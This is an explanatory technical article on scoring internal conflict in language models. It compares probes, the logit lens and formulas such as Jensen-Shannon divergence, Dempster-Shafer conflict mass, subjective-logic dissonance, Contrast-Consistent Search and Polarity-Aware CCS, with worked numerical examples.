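# Measuring internal conflict in language models: candidate scores, their validity and their calibration

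## What internal conflict means and how a model's internal states are read

Internal conflict in a language model means that two readings of the same model, on the same question or on closely linked ones, are inconsistent. One reading is easy to get by asking the model the question and recording the probability it gives each answer. Others come from the intermediate values the model computes before it answers, which sometimes support a different answer. A conflict score measures the strength of this inconsistency as a single number. No standard score exists. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with up to about 70 billion parameters, which anyone can download and run while recording every intermediate step.

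Researchers use the term "context-memory conflict" for cases where a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. For example, a prompt might read "The capital of France is New York. The capital of France is", when the training data repeatedly gave the capital as Paris. Real test sets use similar prompts. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses "Paris is the capital of Italy", followed by "Paris is the capital of" and a blank, and sorts the completions into "Italy" (the model used the prompt), "France" (it used what it had learned) and anything else.

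Models often follow the prompt when it contradicts what they learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single contradicting source between 94 and 100 percent of the time, though the paper also cites earlier work in which a clumsy swap of names made the source look implausible. So "New York" is a fairly likely answer here, but the user can't tell from it what happened to "Paris" inside the model before it answered.

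### Tokens, layers and three ways to take a reading

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. If one leaves out the steps that rescale the numbers, the update that Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, describe comes to

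h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the attention output of layer l and m(l) its feed-forward output. The vector h(l) that the model holds for one token after layer l is a hidden state, and the running sum that it belongs to is the residual stream. Because the layers add, a trace of "Paris" from a middle layer can survive beside a later trace of "New York", unless some layer in between cancels it. At the end, the output layer turns the last hidden state of the last token into a probability for every possible next token. In the France prompt, then, the hidden states to look at are those at the final "is".

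Querying uses only the model's output probabilities. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) define it as giving the model a question q and ranking the candidate answers a by their probability p(a | q). For true-or-false questions, they rescale the two probabilities to sum to 1.

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on hidden states. The usual kind is linear:

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(xW), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

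Here x is the hidden state, W holds one weight for each number in x, and xW is the weighted sum. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives about 0.95 and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05. The researcher finds W by logistic regression on labelled examples, such as hidden states from statements known to be true or false, and then applies it to new hidden states. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives high probability to "yes", while a linear probe on its hidden states gives "no" the higher probability.

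What a probe measures depends on its labels. Zhao and colleagues gave Llama3-8B questions with evidence that either matched or contradicted the answer it gave without evidence. They then trained a probe at each layer to tell these two cases apart, rather than to tell true statements from false ones. Accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90 percent at layer 14. Another probe, trained to predict which source the model would use, kept improving until layer 16, which suggests that the model selects a source after the conflict becomes detectable. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) looked for the same kind of linear separation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B and found that it emerged in a similar pattern in both.

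These detectors identify contradictory input, which is narrower than scoring conflict. They don't compare readings with each other. The main test set of Zhao and colleagues swaps names inside passages, which can make the passages read oddly, so some of that 90 percent may come from the oddness.

As Liu and colleagues point out, the success or failure of any probe does not show whether the model uses the property being probed. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that truth probes may fail to separate conviction from correctness or coherence, so a high reading is not enough to show that the model holds a belief.

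The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state, skipping the layers in between, to show which token that state makes most likely. It needs no training. The decoded answer is called a latent prediction. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses the method to locate contradictory facts that a model learned from its training data. Such conflicts do not need a prompt to create them.

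### Four things that go by the name of conflict

Papers on the subject use "conflict" for at least four situations. The France prompt could produce all of them or only one. The probabilities below are invented.

Two truth probes trained on different data might give opposed readings of the same hidden state, scoring the claim "Paris is the capital of France" at 0.95 and 0.05. Under ignorance, neither probe would favour an answer, and both would give 0.5. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so reporting only the average hides the important difference between conflict and ignorance.

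Sometimes no single claim has opposed readings, but the readings of linked claims cannot all be right together. For example, a probe might give 0.8 to "Paris is the capital of France" and 0.5 to "Paris is not the capital of France". These readings are incoherent because they sum to 1.3 instead of 1. A model that doesn't know the fact can still pass this check, since 0.5 for a claim and 0.5 for its negation are coherent. Passing is therefore little evidence that the model knows the fact. An incoherent result also doesn't mean that the model holds both claims true, since one of the readings in this example is only 0.5.

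Latent predictions can also change from layer to layer. Such a change can indicate a conflict only if an earlier layer clearly favours one answer and a later layer favours an incompatible one. For example, the logit lens might show "Paris" with a probability of 0.7 at layer 20, while the last layer favours "New" (the start of "New York") with 0.9. Even then, the change might be an ordinary correction. Most changes between layers don't meet this condition. If layer 5 favours no answer and layer 20 favours "Paris", the model has only arrived at an answer, as expected in any computation that takes several steps.

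The last situation is a gap between an internal reading and the answer. For example, a truth probe gives 0.05 to "The capital of France is New York", but the model answers "New York" with a probability of 0.9. Liu and colleagues call this kind of query-probe disagreement "cognitive dissonance", without claiming that the model intends anything by it. If the probe had given 0.5, the answer would be more confident than the probe but would not contradict it. Even in the France example, the probe and the answer could both be correct, because the probe estimates whether a statement is true, while the model is continuing a text that has just given New York as the capital.

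Uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question differs from both ignorance and conflict. A well-informed model asked for the capital of Georgia may put 0.5 on Tbilisi and 0.5 on Atlanta, because Georgia is the name of both a country and a US state. The probability sits on two sensible answers instead of spreading over many, as it would under ignorance, and separate readings would agree on the split, which they would not under conflict. If one probe gave 0.95 to Tbilisi and another gave 0.95 to Atlanta, the readings would be opposed, but the first explanation to try would be that the probes picked up different senses of the question.

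The standard measure of uncertainty does not sort these cases out. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, had models rate claims on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and computed the normalised entropy of the seven probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ 7

Normalized entropy (H) measures how widely the probability is spread across the options, not whether those options oppose each other. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all seven share it equally, as in complete ignorance. An even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" gives an H of about 0.36. An even split between "agree" and "somewhat agree", which is hardly a disagreement, gives the same value. Both score far below complete ignorance.

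Uncertainty is still relevant to internal conflict, because some of the uncertainty in an answer may well come from contradictory training data. *Where Knowledge Collides* cites a data set of disputed facts, DynamicQA, on which models showed more uncertainty than on settled facts. We cannot tell from the output alone how much of the uncertainty comes from contradictory data.

### Where "dissonance" comes from, and the dispute over GPT-4o

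The psychologist Leon Festinger introduced cognitive dissonance in the 1950s as the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions clash. This discomfort pushes them to change a belief or action, or to explain the clash away. A smoker who learns that smoking kills may quit, but the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) that the smoker is more likely to find fault with the evidence or remember a grandmother who chain-smoked to 90.

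Papers on language models use "conflict" in several senses. Liu and colleagues mean a mismatch between a probe's reading of the model's internal states and the model's output. Qi and Lerman mean a clash between a model's earlier stance and new outside evidence. In their tests on 12 health claims, measures of internal uncertainty correlated only weakly with persuasion (0.18 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.19 in Llama-3.3-70B), accounting for less than 4 percent of the variance.

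The best-known use is also the closest to Festinger's work. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) borrowed the "induced compliance" experiment, in which people write an essay against their own view and then tend to shift towards it. They had GPT-4o write 50 essays for Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 on the normal distribution as a control. They then asked it to ignore the essay and rate Putin from its broad knowledge, but the ratings still matched the essay's stance. On a standardised scale, they averaged 1.04 after a positive essay, about 0 after a control and −1.03 after a negative one.

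Lehr and colleagues recognized the obvious explanation, that a model predicts text from the text before it, so a warm essay makes warm ratings more likely. Their second study, with 900 runs, was meant to distinguish this from something closer to the human effect. Half the prompts ordered GPT-4o to write a given essay, and half told it that it could choose freely but hinted at which essay would be more useful. They predicted that this would make no difference to a machine, but the gap between the positive and negative conditions was 3.2 standard deviations under orders and 4.2 with the nominal choice. Adjusting for the quality of the essays, as rated by Claude 3.5, did not remove the effect. They concluded that GPT-4o shows a "functional analog" of human selfhood.

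Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that everything a model does runs through its context window, so researchers cannot treat the context window as a rival hypothesis and reject it. They repeated the first study three times with a new condition, in which the user supplied a finished essay. The ratings shifted with the essay regardless of who wrote it. Lehr and colleagues replied in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had only claimed mimicry, not sentience, and that new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

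The experiment by Cummins and colleagues seriously weakens the first study as evidence of dissonance, since dissonance is supposed to follow from one's own act. But Lehr and colleagues had already granted that the first study, taken alone, could be a context effect. Their main evidence is the effect of choice, which Cummins and colleagues did not test. Cummins and colleagues argue only that small changes of wording, such as adding "you may freely choose", often change a model's output substantially.

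The effect of choice is also in doubt in humans. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, led by Vaidis and Sleegers (2024), repeated the essay experiment with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Writing the essay shifted people's attitudes, but being free to choose whether to write it did not shift them further. GPT-4o therefore matches the textbook result better than the people in the replication did. A model that has learned the result from textbooks might reproduce it without any process like the human one.

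Who is right hardly matters for a conflict score, because experiments of this kind record what a model writes and do not measure its internal states. OpenAI offered GPT-4o only as a service, so outside researchers could not probe its hidden states. The shift in ratings does not reveal those states either. A model could have no internal conflict and still give different ratings after positive and negative essays. After a positive essay, for example, every probe and every layer might favour a good rating. Answers can also change when the prompt contains no contradiction. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study in which irrelevant text before a question caused six models, in over 60 percent of cases, not to give the answer they had learned. Internal readings can also conflict in a model whose answer never changes.

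### The order of work

Anyone who wants to build a conflict score, or to judge one, has five jobs, and it helps to do them in this order.

1. Choose a formula. It has to give a high value to 0.95 against 0.05 and a low one to 0.5 against 0.5, or it will count ignorance as conflict.
2. Choose what to compare: a statement with its negation, two probes, several layers, or an internal reading with the answer. The same formula means something different in each case.
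3. Test the score on known conflicts, such as the France prompt, where the experimenter put the contradiction there and knows which prompts lack one.
4. Rule out other explanations. An ambiguous question, an odd turn of phrase or a badly trained probe can all push two readings apart.
5. Calibrate the score against the model's errors, so that a given value corresponds to a known chance of a wrong answer. This comes last because hard questions may raise both the score and the error rate, and a score can then predict mistakes quite well without measuring conflict.

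## Choosing a formula that separates contradiction from ignorance

The simplest conflict score is the distance between two readings. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that two readings give to the same claim, the absolute difference is

|p₁ − p₂|

The same arithmetic works for any pair of readings. To compare a statement with its negation, as the Contradiction Index does, the user must first subtract one of the readings from 1. For example, a reading of 0.05 for "Paris is not the capital of France" becomes 0.95 for "Paris is the capital of France".

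The absolute difference meets the basic requirement, since it gives 0.90 to readings of 0.95 and 0.05, which flatly contradict each other, and 0 to a pair of 0.5s. But it also gives 0.45, half the score of that contradiction, to readings of 0.95 and 0.5, which don't contradict each other because the first favours the claim and the second favours neither side.

### Two ways to refine the difference

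One remedy is to multiply the difference by the confidence of the less confident reading, as Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, did with two probes trained on different ethical theories:

|p₁ − p₂| × min(c₁, c₂), with c = 2|p − 0.5|

A reading of 0.5 has a confidence c of 0, and a reading of 0 or 1 has a confidence of 1. Readings of 0.95 and 0.05 each have a confidence of 0.9, so the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If either reading is 0.5, its confidence is 0, so the score is 0 whatever the other reading is.

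The Jensen-Shannon divergence takes another route. It averages the readings, computes the entropy of that average, and subtracts the average entropy of the separate readings:

JS = H((p₁ + p₂) / 2) − (H(p₁) + H(p₂)) / 2

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of a true-or-false reading p. It is 1 for a reading of 0.5 and about 0.29 for a reading of 0.95 or 0.05. Two readings of 0.5 average 0.5, which has an entropy of 1. Each reading also has an entropy of 1, so subtracting their average entropy leaves 0. Readings of 0.95 and 0.05 also average 0.5, but each has an entropy of only about 0.29, so the subtraction leaves about 0.71 bits, which come from the disagreement.

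The table gives the results of the three formulas for four pairs. The last column gives the entropy of the average alone, without the subtraction.

| Readings | Situation | Absolute difference | Weighted difference | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | Entropy of the average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95 | Agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | Ignorance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | Contradiction | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 1 |
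| 0.95, 0.5 | One confident reading, one undecided | 0.45 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

All three formulas separate contradiction from ignorance, unlike the entropy of the average, but they give different scores in the last row. A score of 0 is right for measuring whether the readings contradict each other, while 0.45 is better for measuring how much it matters which reading one trusts, because switching from one reading to the other changes the probability by 0.45.

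The weighted difference doesn't account for whether the two readings favour different answers, so it can rank a pair that agrees on the answer above a pair that disagrees. These four pairs don't show this flaw, but others do. Readings of 0.99 and 0.75 both favour the claim and score 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12, while readings of 0.6 and 0.4 favour opposite answers and score 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

With the weighted difference, two readings on the same side of 0.5 can score at most 0.125 (at 1 and 0.75), so any pair that scores higher must fall on opposite sides. The corresponding limits are 0.5 for the absolute difference and about 0.31 bits for the divergence, both at 1 and 0.5. Anyone who uses the weighted difference can also set it to 0 whenever both readings fall on the same side.

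The divergence can score a moderate contradiction below a pair in which one reading is confident and the other undecided. Readings of 0.75 and 0.25 score 0.19 bits, while readings of 0.95 and 0.5 score 0.21 bits. The weighted difference ranks the pairs in the desired order, giving the first 0.25 and the second 0.

The divergence also works unchanged with more than two answers. If the candidates are Paris, Lyon and New York, each reading becomes a list of three probabilities, and the formula averages the lists. It also takes any number of readings, though this can hide a single reading that disagrees with the rest. Suppose nine layers give a claim a probability of 0.95 and a tenth gives it 0.05. The divergence across all ten is about 0.30 bits, compared with 0.71 between the tenth layer and any one of the others. With many readings, the largest pairwise score is worth reporting as well.

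### An ancestor of the product formulas

Psychologists have faced the same choice. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, proposed that a brain system monitors conflict between competing processes and triggers tighter control when conflict is high. They linked this system to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the frontal lobe. They needed a number for conflict to simulate the system, so they defined conflict as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations, such as two responses that a person can't give at once.

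They started from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's three conditions for a measure of conflict. The measure should rise with the number of competing responses and with their activation, and it should peak when their activations are equal. Berlyne's own measure was entropy multiplied by average activation. Multiplying by average activation keeps the score low in cases of ignorance, where two responses have high entropy but are both barely active.

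Botvinick and colleagues preferred a measure that did not require them to convert activations into probabilities. They used Hopfield energy, a quantity from the theory of neural networks:

E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ

Here a is the activation of a response and w is the weight of the connection between two responses, which is negative when they inhibit each other. For two responses with a weight of −1, and with each pair counted once, the energy is a₁ × a₂. It is above 0 only when both responses are active, and is 0 when only one or neither is.

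They then added this measure, with no new parameters to tune, to existing network models of psychological tasks, including the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. Energy among the model's responses was higher when the word and the ink clashed, as with "red" printed in green, than when they matched or when the word was neutral. Brain-imaging studies had found the same ordering of activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, and this match supports the theory of the brain. For measuring conflict in language models, the result shows only that a simple product can detect a known clash in a small network whose responses the modellers had labelled in advance.

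The product also has a flaw, because it can be the same for similar activations and very different ones. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* (Nozari, 2020) defends a conflict-based account of how speakers catch their own errors, in which errors are likely when several words have similar activations. Activations of 0.3 and 0.3 are a tie between two weak candidates, while 0.1 and 0.9 have a clear winner, but both pairs have a product of 0.09.

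A product can also fail badly on a language model if one applies it to the wrong numbers. Activations in the Stroop model can all be low at the same time, but the probabilities in a single reading have to sum to 1. A reading of 0.5 for "true" and 0.5 for "false" gives the highest possible product, 0.25, even when the even split reflects complete ignorance. Using the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so no natural zero marks an answer as inactive.

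Multiplying the confidences of two separate readings avoids this, because an undecided reading has a confidence of 0 and so makes the product 0. The weighted difference is already close to this product. When two readings fall on opposite sides of 0.5, the difference between them equals the average of their confidences, (c₁ + c₂) / 2. If their confidences are also equal, the weighted difference is exactly c₁ × c₂.

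Conflict in these models is also distinct from error. According to *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN*, a paper on brain signals after errors and correct responses, simulated conflict is especially large on errors but can also appear on correct trials. It should peak after the response on errors and before the response on correct trials.

### The conflict mass of Dempster-Shafer theory

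A single probability of 0.5 does not distinguish "the evidence is balanced" from "there is no evidence". Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence from several sources, can represent the difference. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a source distributes a total belief of 1 over sets of answers as well as single answers. For a true-or-false claim, it can put some of its belief on "true", some on "false" and the rest on the set {true, false}, meaning "either". The theory calls these amounts masses. A source with no evidence has a mass of 1 on "either".

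To combine two sources, one multiplies every mass of the first by every mass of the second. Some of the products belong to pairs of sets with no answer in common, such as "true" and "false". Their sum is the conflict mass:

conflict mass = Σ m₁(A) × m₂(B), over all A and B that share no answer

Suppose one source assigns a mass of 0.9 to "true" and 0.1 to "either", while another assigns 0.9 to "false" and 0.1 to "either". "True" and "false" are the only incompatible pair, so the conflict mass is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If one source instead assigned all its mass to "either", the conflict mass would be 0.

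A probe outputs a probability, which the user has to convert into masses, and a careless choice of conversion makes the score invalid. The obvious conversion assigns p to "true", 1 − p to "false" and nothing to "either". Two readings of 0.5 then produce a conflict mass of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, although the readings are identical and neither favours an answer.

A better conversion assigns a mass equal to the reading's confidence c to the favoured answer and the remainder to "either". A reading of 0.95 becomes 0.9 on "true" and 0.1 on "either". Splitting the 0.1 evenly between the two answers recovers the original probability of 0.95. The even split is an established rule from the Transferable Belief Model, a variant of the theory that Guo and colleagues also describe.

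With this conversion, the conflict mass is c₁ × c₂ if the readings are opposed and 0 if they aren't. The four pairs in the table score 0, 0, 0.81 and 0, the same as with the weighted difference. Readings of 0.99 and 0.75 also score 0, which fixes the flaw described above. However, the conversion assumes that a reading near 0.5 reflects missing evidence rather than balanced evidence.

The conflict mass is easier to defend than Dempster's rule of combination, which discards it and rescales the other products so that they sum to 1. Suppose one source puts 0.9 on Paris and 0.1 on Lyon, while another puts 0.9 on New York and 0.1 on Lyon. Lyon is the only answer they share, with a product of 0.01, so the conflict mass is 0.99. After rescaling, Lyon has a mass of 1, although each source gave it only 0.1. Guo and colleagues call the rule's handling of conflicting sources a weakness, and they cite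 Dubois and Prade's argument that no single combination rule suits every situation.

This is less of a problem for a conflict score if one records the conflict mass before rescaling and ignores the combined result. But the rule also assumes independent sources, and two probes on the same hidden state are hardly independent, so the 0.81 above is best read as an index of conflict, not a probability.

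### Vacuity and dissonance in subjective logic

Subjective logic, developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, goes a step further and keeps count of the evidence for each answer. Let eₖ be the amount of evidence for answer k, out of K possible answers. With the default settings, each answer also starts with one unit that counts as no evidence:

αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σ αₖ

The expected probability of an answer is αₖ / S. The belief in it is smaller, because the starting unit doesn't count:

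bₖ = eₖ / S, vacuity = K / S

The beliefs and the vacuity sum to 1. Vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence, and it shrinks as evidence of any kind comes in. Dissonance measures how evenly the evidence supports rival answers:

dissonance = Σᵢ bᵢ × [Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ Bal(bⱼ, bᵢ) / Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ]

Bal(bⱼ, bᵢ) = 1 − |bⱼ − bᵢ| / (bⱼ + bᵢ), or 0 if either belief is 0

The balance term, Bal, is 1 when two answers have equal belief and falls towards 0 as one holds a larger share of their combined belief. For each answer, the formula averages its balance with the other answers, giving more weight to those with more belief. It then multiplies that average by the answer's own belief and adds up the results. With only two answers, the total is twice the smaller belief.

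Hu and Khan (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, illustrate the two measures with a classifier that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative. One sentence calls a restaurant bad but its food acceptable for the price, and gets α = (50, 50). Another, "Deep learning is data hungry", isn't a review at all and gets (1, 1). A thoroughly damning review gets (1, 99). Working the formulas through gives these values:

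| α | Evidence | Expected probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) | 49 and 49 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| (1, 1) | None | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 99) | 0 and 98 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |

The mixed review and the irrelevant sentence have the same probabilities, so they have the same entropy. Vacuity and dissonance separate them completely, because the mixed review contains conflicting evidence and the irrelevant sentence contains none.

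Zhao (2022) proves in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* that vacuity and dissonance never add up to more than 1. With two answers, dissonance is twice the smaller belief, which can't exceed the sum of both beliefs, and that sum is 1 minus the vacuity. The two measures therefore can't both be high, which makes them suitable for distinguishing missing evidence from conflicting evidence.

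In the same dissertation, Zhao applies the formula for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, entropy of the average minus average entropy, to many predictions from one network and calls the result epistemic uncertainty. This measure does not separate clashing from missing evidence. The divergence separated them well in the first table, but its inputs there were different.

The values of α define a Dirichlet distribution over possible probabilities. With (50, 50), nearly all of the distribution lies close to 0.5, so probabilities drawn from it are similar and their divergence is only about 0.007 bits. With (1, 1), every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the draws are scattered and their divergence is about 0.28 bits. Divergence is therefore higher for ignorance than for contradiction. It measures disagreement between readings and can miss conflict within the evidence behind a single reading,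 which is what dissonance measures. If two probes both give 0.5 because there is strong evidence on both sides behind each reading, no formula that compares their outputs will detect the conflict.

### Why a probe's probability is not enough

Vacuity and dissonance can't be computed from the standard probe's output alone, because the probe outputs a probability, which fixes the ratio between the values of α but not their size. A probability of 0.5 is consistent with both (50, 50) and (1, 1). Anyone who computes dissonance from it has to assume a total S, and that assumption determines whether the result is 0.98 (S = 100) or 0 (S = 2).

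One way around this is to train a network to output evidence directly, as *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2020) describes. The last step of an ordinary classifier, softmax, forces the outputs to sum to 1. An evidential network replaces softmax with a function whose outputs only have to be 0 or more, and treats those outputs as the evidence e. Training minimises the average squared error between the correct label and the probabilities, with the average taken over the Dirichlet distribution.

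This isn't enough to make the amounts trustworthy. Hu and colleagues note that the labels don't directly test the quality of the predicted distribution, and that such networks can still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. They added artificial examples from outside the training data and rewarded high vacuity on them. Hu and Khan did something similar for text, using unrelated data sets and distorted versions of the training sentences. Whether such a model gives an input low vacuity therefore depends partly on which outside examples its trainers chose.

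Zhao instead estimated evidence from distance, in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. Each labelled node near a new node counts as evidence for its own class, and it counts for less the longer the path between them. On six graph data sets, dissonance was the best of the measures tested at detecting misclassified nodes, and vacuity was the best at detecting nodes from classes missing from the training data. This supports measuring the two separately, but the network had been trained towards high dissonance near class boundaries and high vacuity far from labelled nodes. Ordinary probes are not trained this way. One could count the labelled hidden states near a new one in the same way, but the evidence would then depend on how one measures distance and how quickly the contributions shrink with it.

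Anyone with only two probes can also use a simple conversion, which assumes that all of a probe's evidence supports the answer it favours. A reading of 0.95 then corresponds to 18 units of evidence for "true" and none for "false", because 19 / 20 = 0.95. A reading of 0.5 corresponds to no evidence. Readings of 0.95 and 0.05 add up to 18 units on each side, which gives a dissonance of 0.95 and a vacuity of 0.05. Two readings of 0.5 give a dissonance of 0 and a vacuity of 1, while readings of 0.95 and 0.5 give a dissonance of 0 and a vacuity of 0.1.

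That is the right ordering, but it depends largely on the assumption, which rules out mixed evidence within a single probe. Adding the evidence also counts it twice if both probes learned from the same training statements. The conversion also gives weak disagreements relatively high scores. Readings of 0.6 and 0.4 get a dissonance of 0.33, compared with 0.04 from the weighted difference. Researchers who report this score should state the conversion they used, since a different one could give quite different values from the same probes.

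### Matching the formula to the question

For a true-or-false claim and two readings, the conflict mass with the confidence-based conversion is the best default. It is high only when both readings are confident and favour different answers. The weighted difference behaves almost the same way if we set it to 0 when both readings favour the same answer. Neither score detects a confident reading paired with an undecided one, which is a drawback when the aim is to find answers that are much more confident than the model's internal readings justify. The absolute difference suits that aim better and is easy to explain as a gap in probability.

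The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the natural choice for questions with many possible answers or for comparisons of many readings. It should be reported with the entropy of each reading, since a middling value can come from a moderate contradiction or from one undecided reading. Vacuity and dissonance can show whether a single undecided reading has conflicting evidence behind it or none, which the other formulas can't. They are worth using only when the amount of evidence comes from training or from counting examples, not from a guess at S.

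All these formulas assume that the probes' readings are accurate. If two probes output 0.95 and 0.05 but are so overconfident that 0.75 and 0.25 would be accurate, the weighted difference should be 0.25 instead of 0.81. Choosing a different formula doesn't correct this error, so the probes need calibrating before their outputs are compared.

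## Scoring a statement against its negation

The simplest comparison applies one probe to a claim and then to its negation. The two outputs should sum to 1, and if they don't, the probe may be at fault rather than the model. Researchers first used this rule to train probes and only later to score models, which makes the scores hard to interpret.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

An ordinary probe learns from statements that people have labelled true or false, so it depends on what people know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It has five steps:

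1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions and write out each one with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each pair is true, but nobody marks which.
2. Run both texts through the model and record a hidden state for each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Otherwise the probe could tell the two groups apart by their last word alone.
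4. Train a linear probe to turn each hidden state into a probability, with the weights that minimise the loss below.
5. To answer a question, average the reading of the "Yes" text with 1 minus the reading of the "No" text.

If p₊ and p₋ are the readings of the "Yes" and "No" texts, the loss for one question is

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is 0 when the readings sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises the smaller of the two readings. The confidence loss wouldn't work alone, because a probe could reduce it to 0 by giving 0 to everything. Readings of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total loss of 0.25, while 0.95 and 0.05 have a total loss of 0.0025. Two readings of 0.95 have a total loss of 1.71.

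CCS answered 71.2 percent of the questions correctly, averaged over ten data sets and five models. Querying the models, with an adjustment to balance the two answers, reached 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7 percent. The CCS loss doesn't determine whether a high reading means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues tried both on the test set and kept the better result, which can only raise the accuracy reported for CCS.

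In a second experiment, which bears more directly on conflict, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of the answers given by a model called UnifiedQA from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The misleading text therefore changed the model's output but left information about the right answer in its hidden states.

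### Polarity-Aware CCS

CCS compares two endings of the same text. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, added a second statement that opposes the first, and turned the comparison into two scores. Their statements concern stereotypes. One pair consists of the safe statement "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and the harmful statement "Women are too emotional to lead". Adding "Yes" and "No" to each gives four inputs, and the probe gives a reading for each:

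- s₊ for the safe statement with "Yes"
- s₋ for the safe statement with "No"
- h₊ for the harmful statement with "Yes"
- h₋ for the harmful statement with "No"

They train the probe with the ordinary CCS loss, which compares s₊ with s₋ and h₊ with h₋ but never compares the safe statement with the harmful one. The scores then make that missing comparison. The first score is the Contradiction Index:

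CI = s₊ × h₊ + s₋ × h₋

The first product is high when the probe favours "Yes" for both statements, and the second is high when it favours "No" for both. If the statements are opposites, either result would be a contradiction, so lower values are better.

The second score, Polar Consistency, starts from the idea that accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one. In that case s₊ should be close to h₋, and s₋ close to h₊:

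PC = ½ [(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²] × sign(s₊ − h₊) × sign(h₋ − s₋)

The bracket measures how far the readings depart from this pattern. Each sign factor is 1 or −1, or 0 if the difference is 0. The sign factors make the score negative when the probe gives a higher reading to one statement with "Yes" after it and to the other with "No" after it. Sadiekh and colleagues expect consistent readings to give a small positive value.

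Anyone who implements this should use the version in the AAAI proceedings, because the earlier preprint (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) has h₋ − h₋ in the last factor, which would make every score 0. The preprint also gives the number of models as 16 in one place and 18 in another, while the conference version has 16 throughout.

Sadiekh and colleagues trained probes at every layer of models ranging from 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma. They used a mixed set of 622 statement pairs and a set of 625 pairs in which one statement is always the negation of the other. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless token "ttt" throughout the second set.

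In models with at least 2 billion parameters, that replacement changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 and the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average. Switching from the negated pairs to the mixed set, where many pairs are rephrasings instead of strict negations, changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The word "not" therefore affects the scores much more than the style of the pair does. Both scores were also lower in instruction-tuned models than in base models, which Sadiekh and colleagues interpret as less internal conflict.

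The Contradiction Index alone would not exclude a probe that detects only the word "not". Almost every negated pair has the word in exactly one of its two statements, so the probe would give them opposite readings and get a perfect index of 0. The control analysis would still exclude this probe because it required an accuracy of at least 0.625. The word occurs in 52.8 percent of the harmful statements and 47.5 percent of the safe ones, and these rates are too close for the probe to reach that accuracy.

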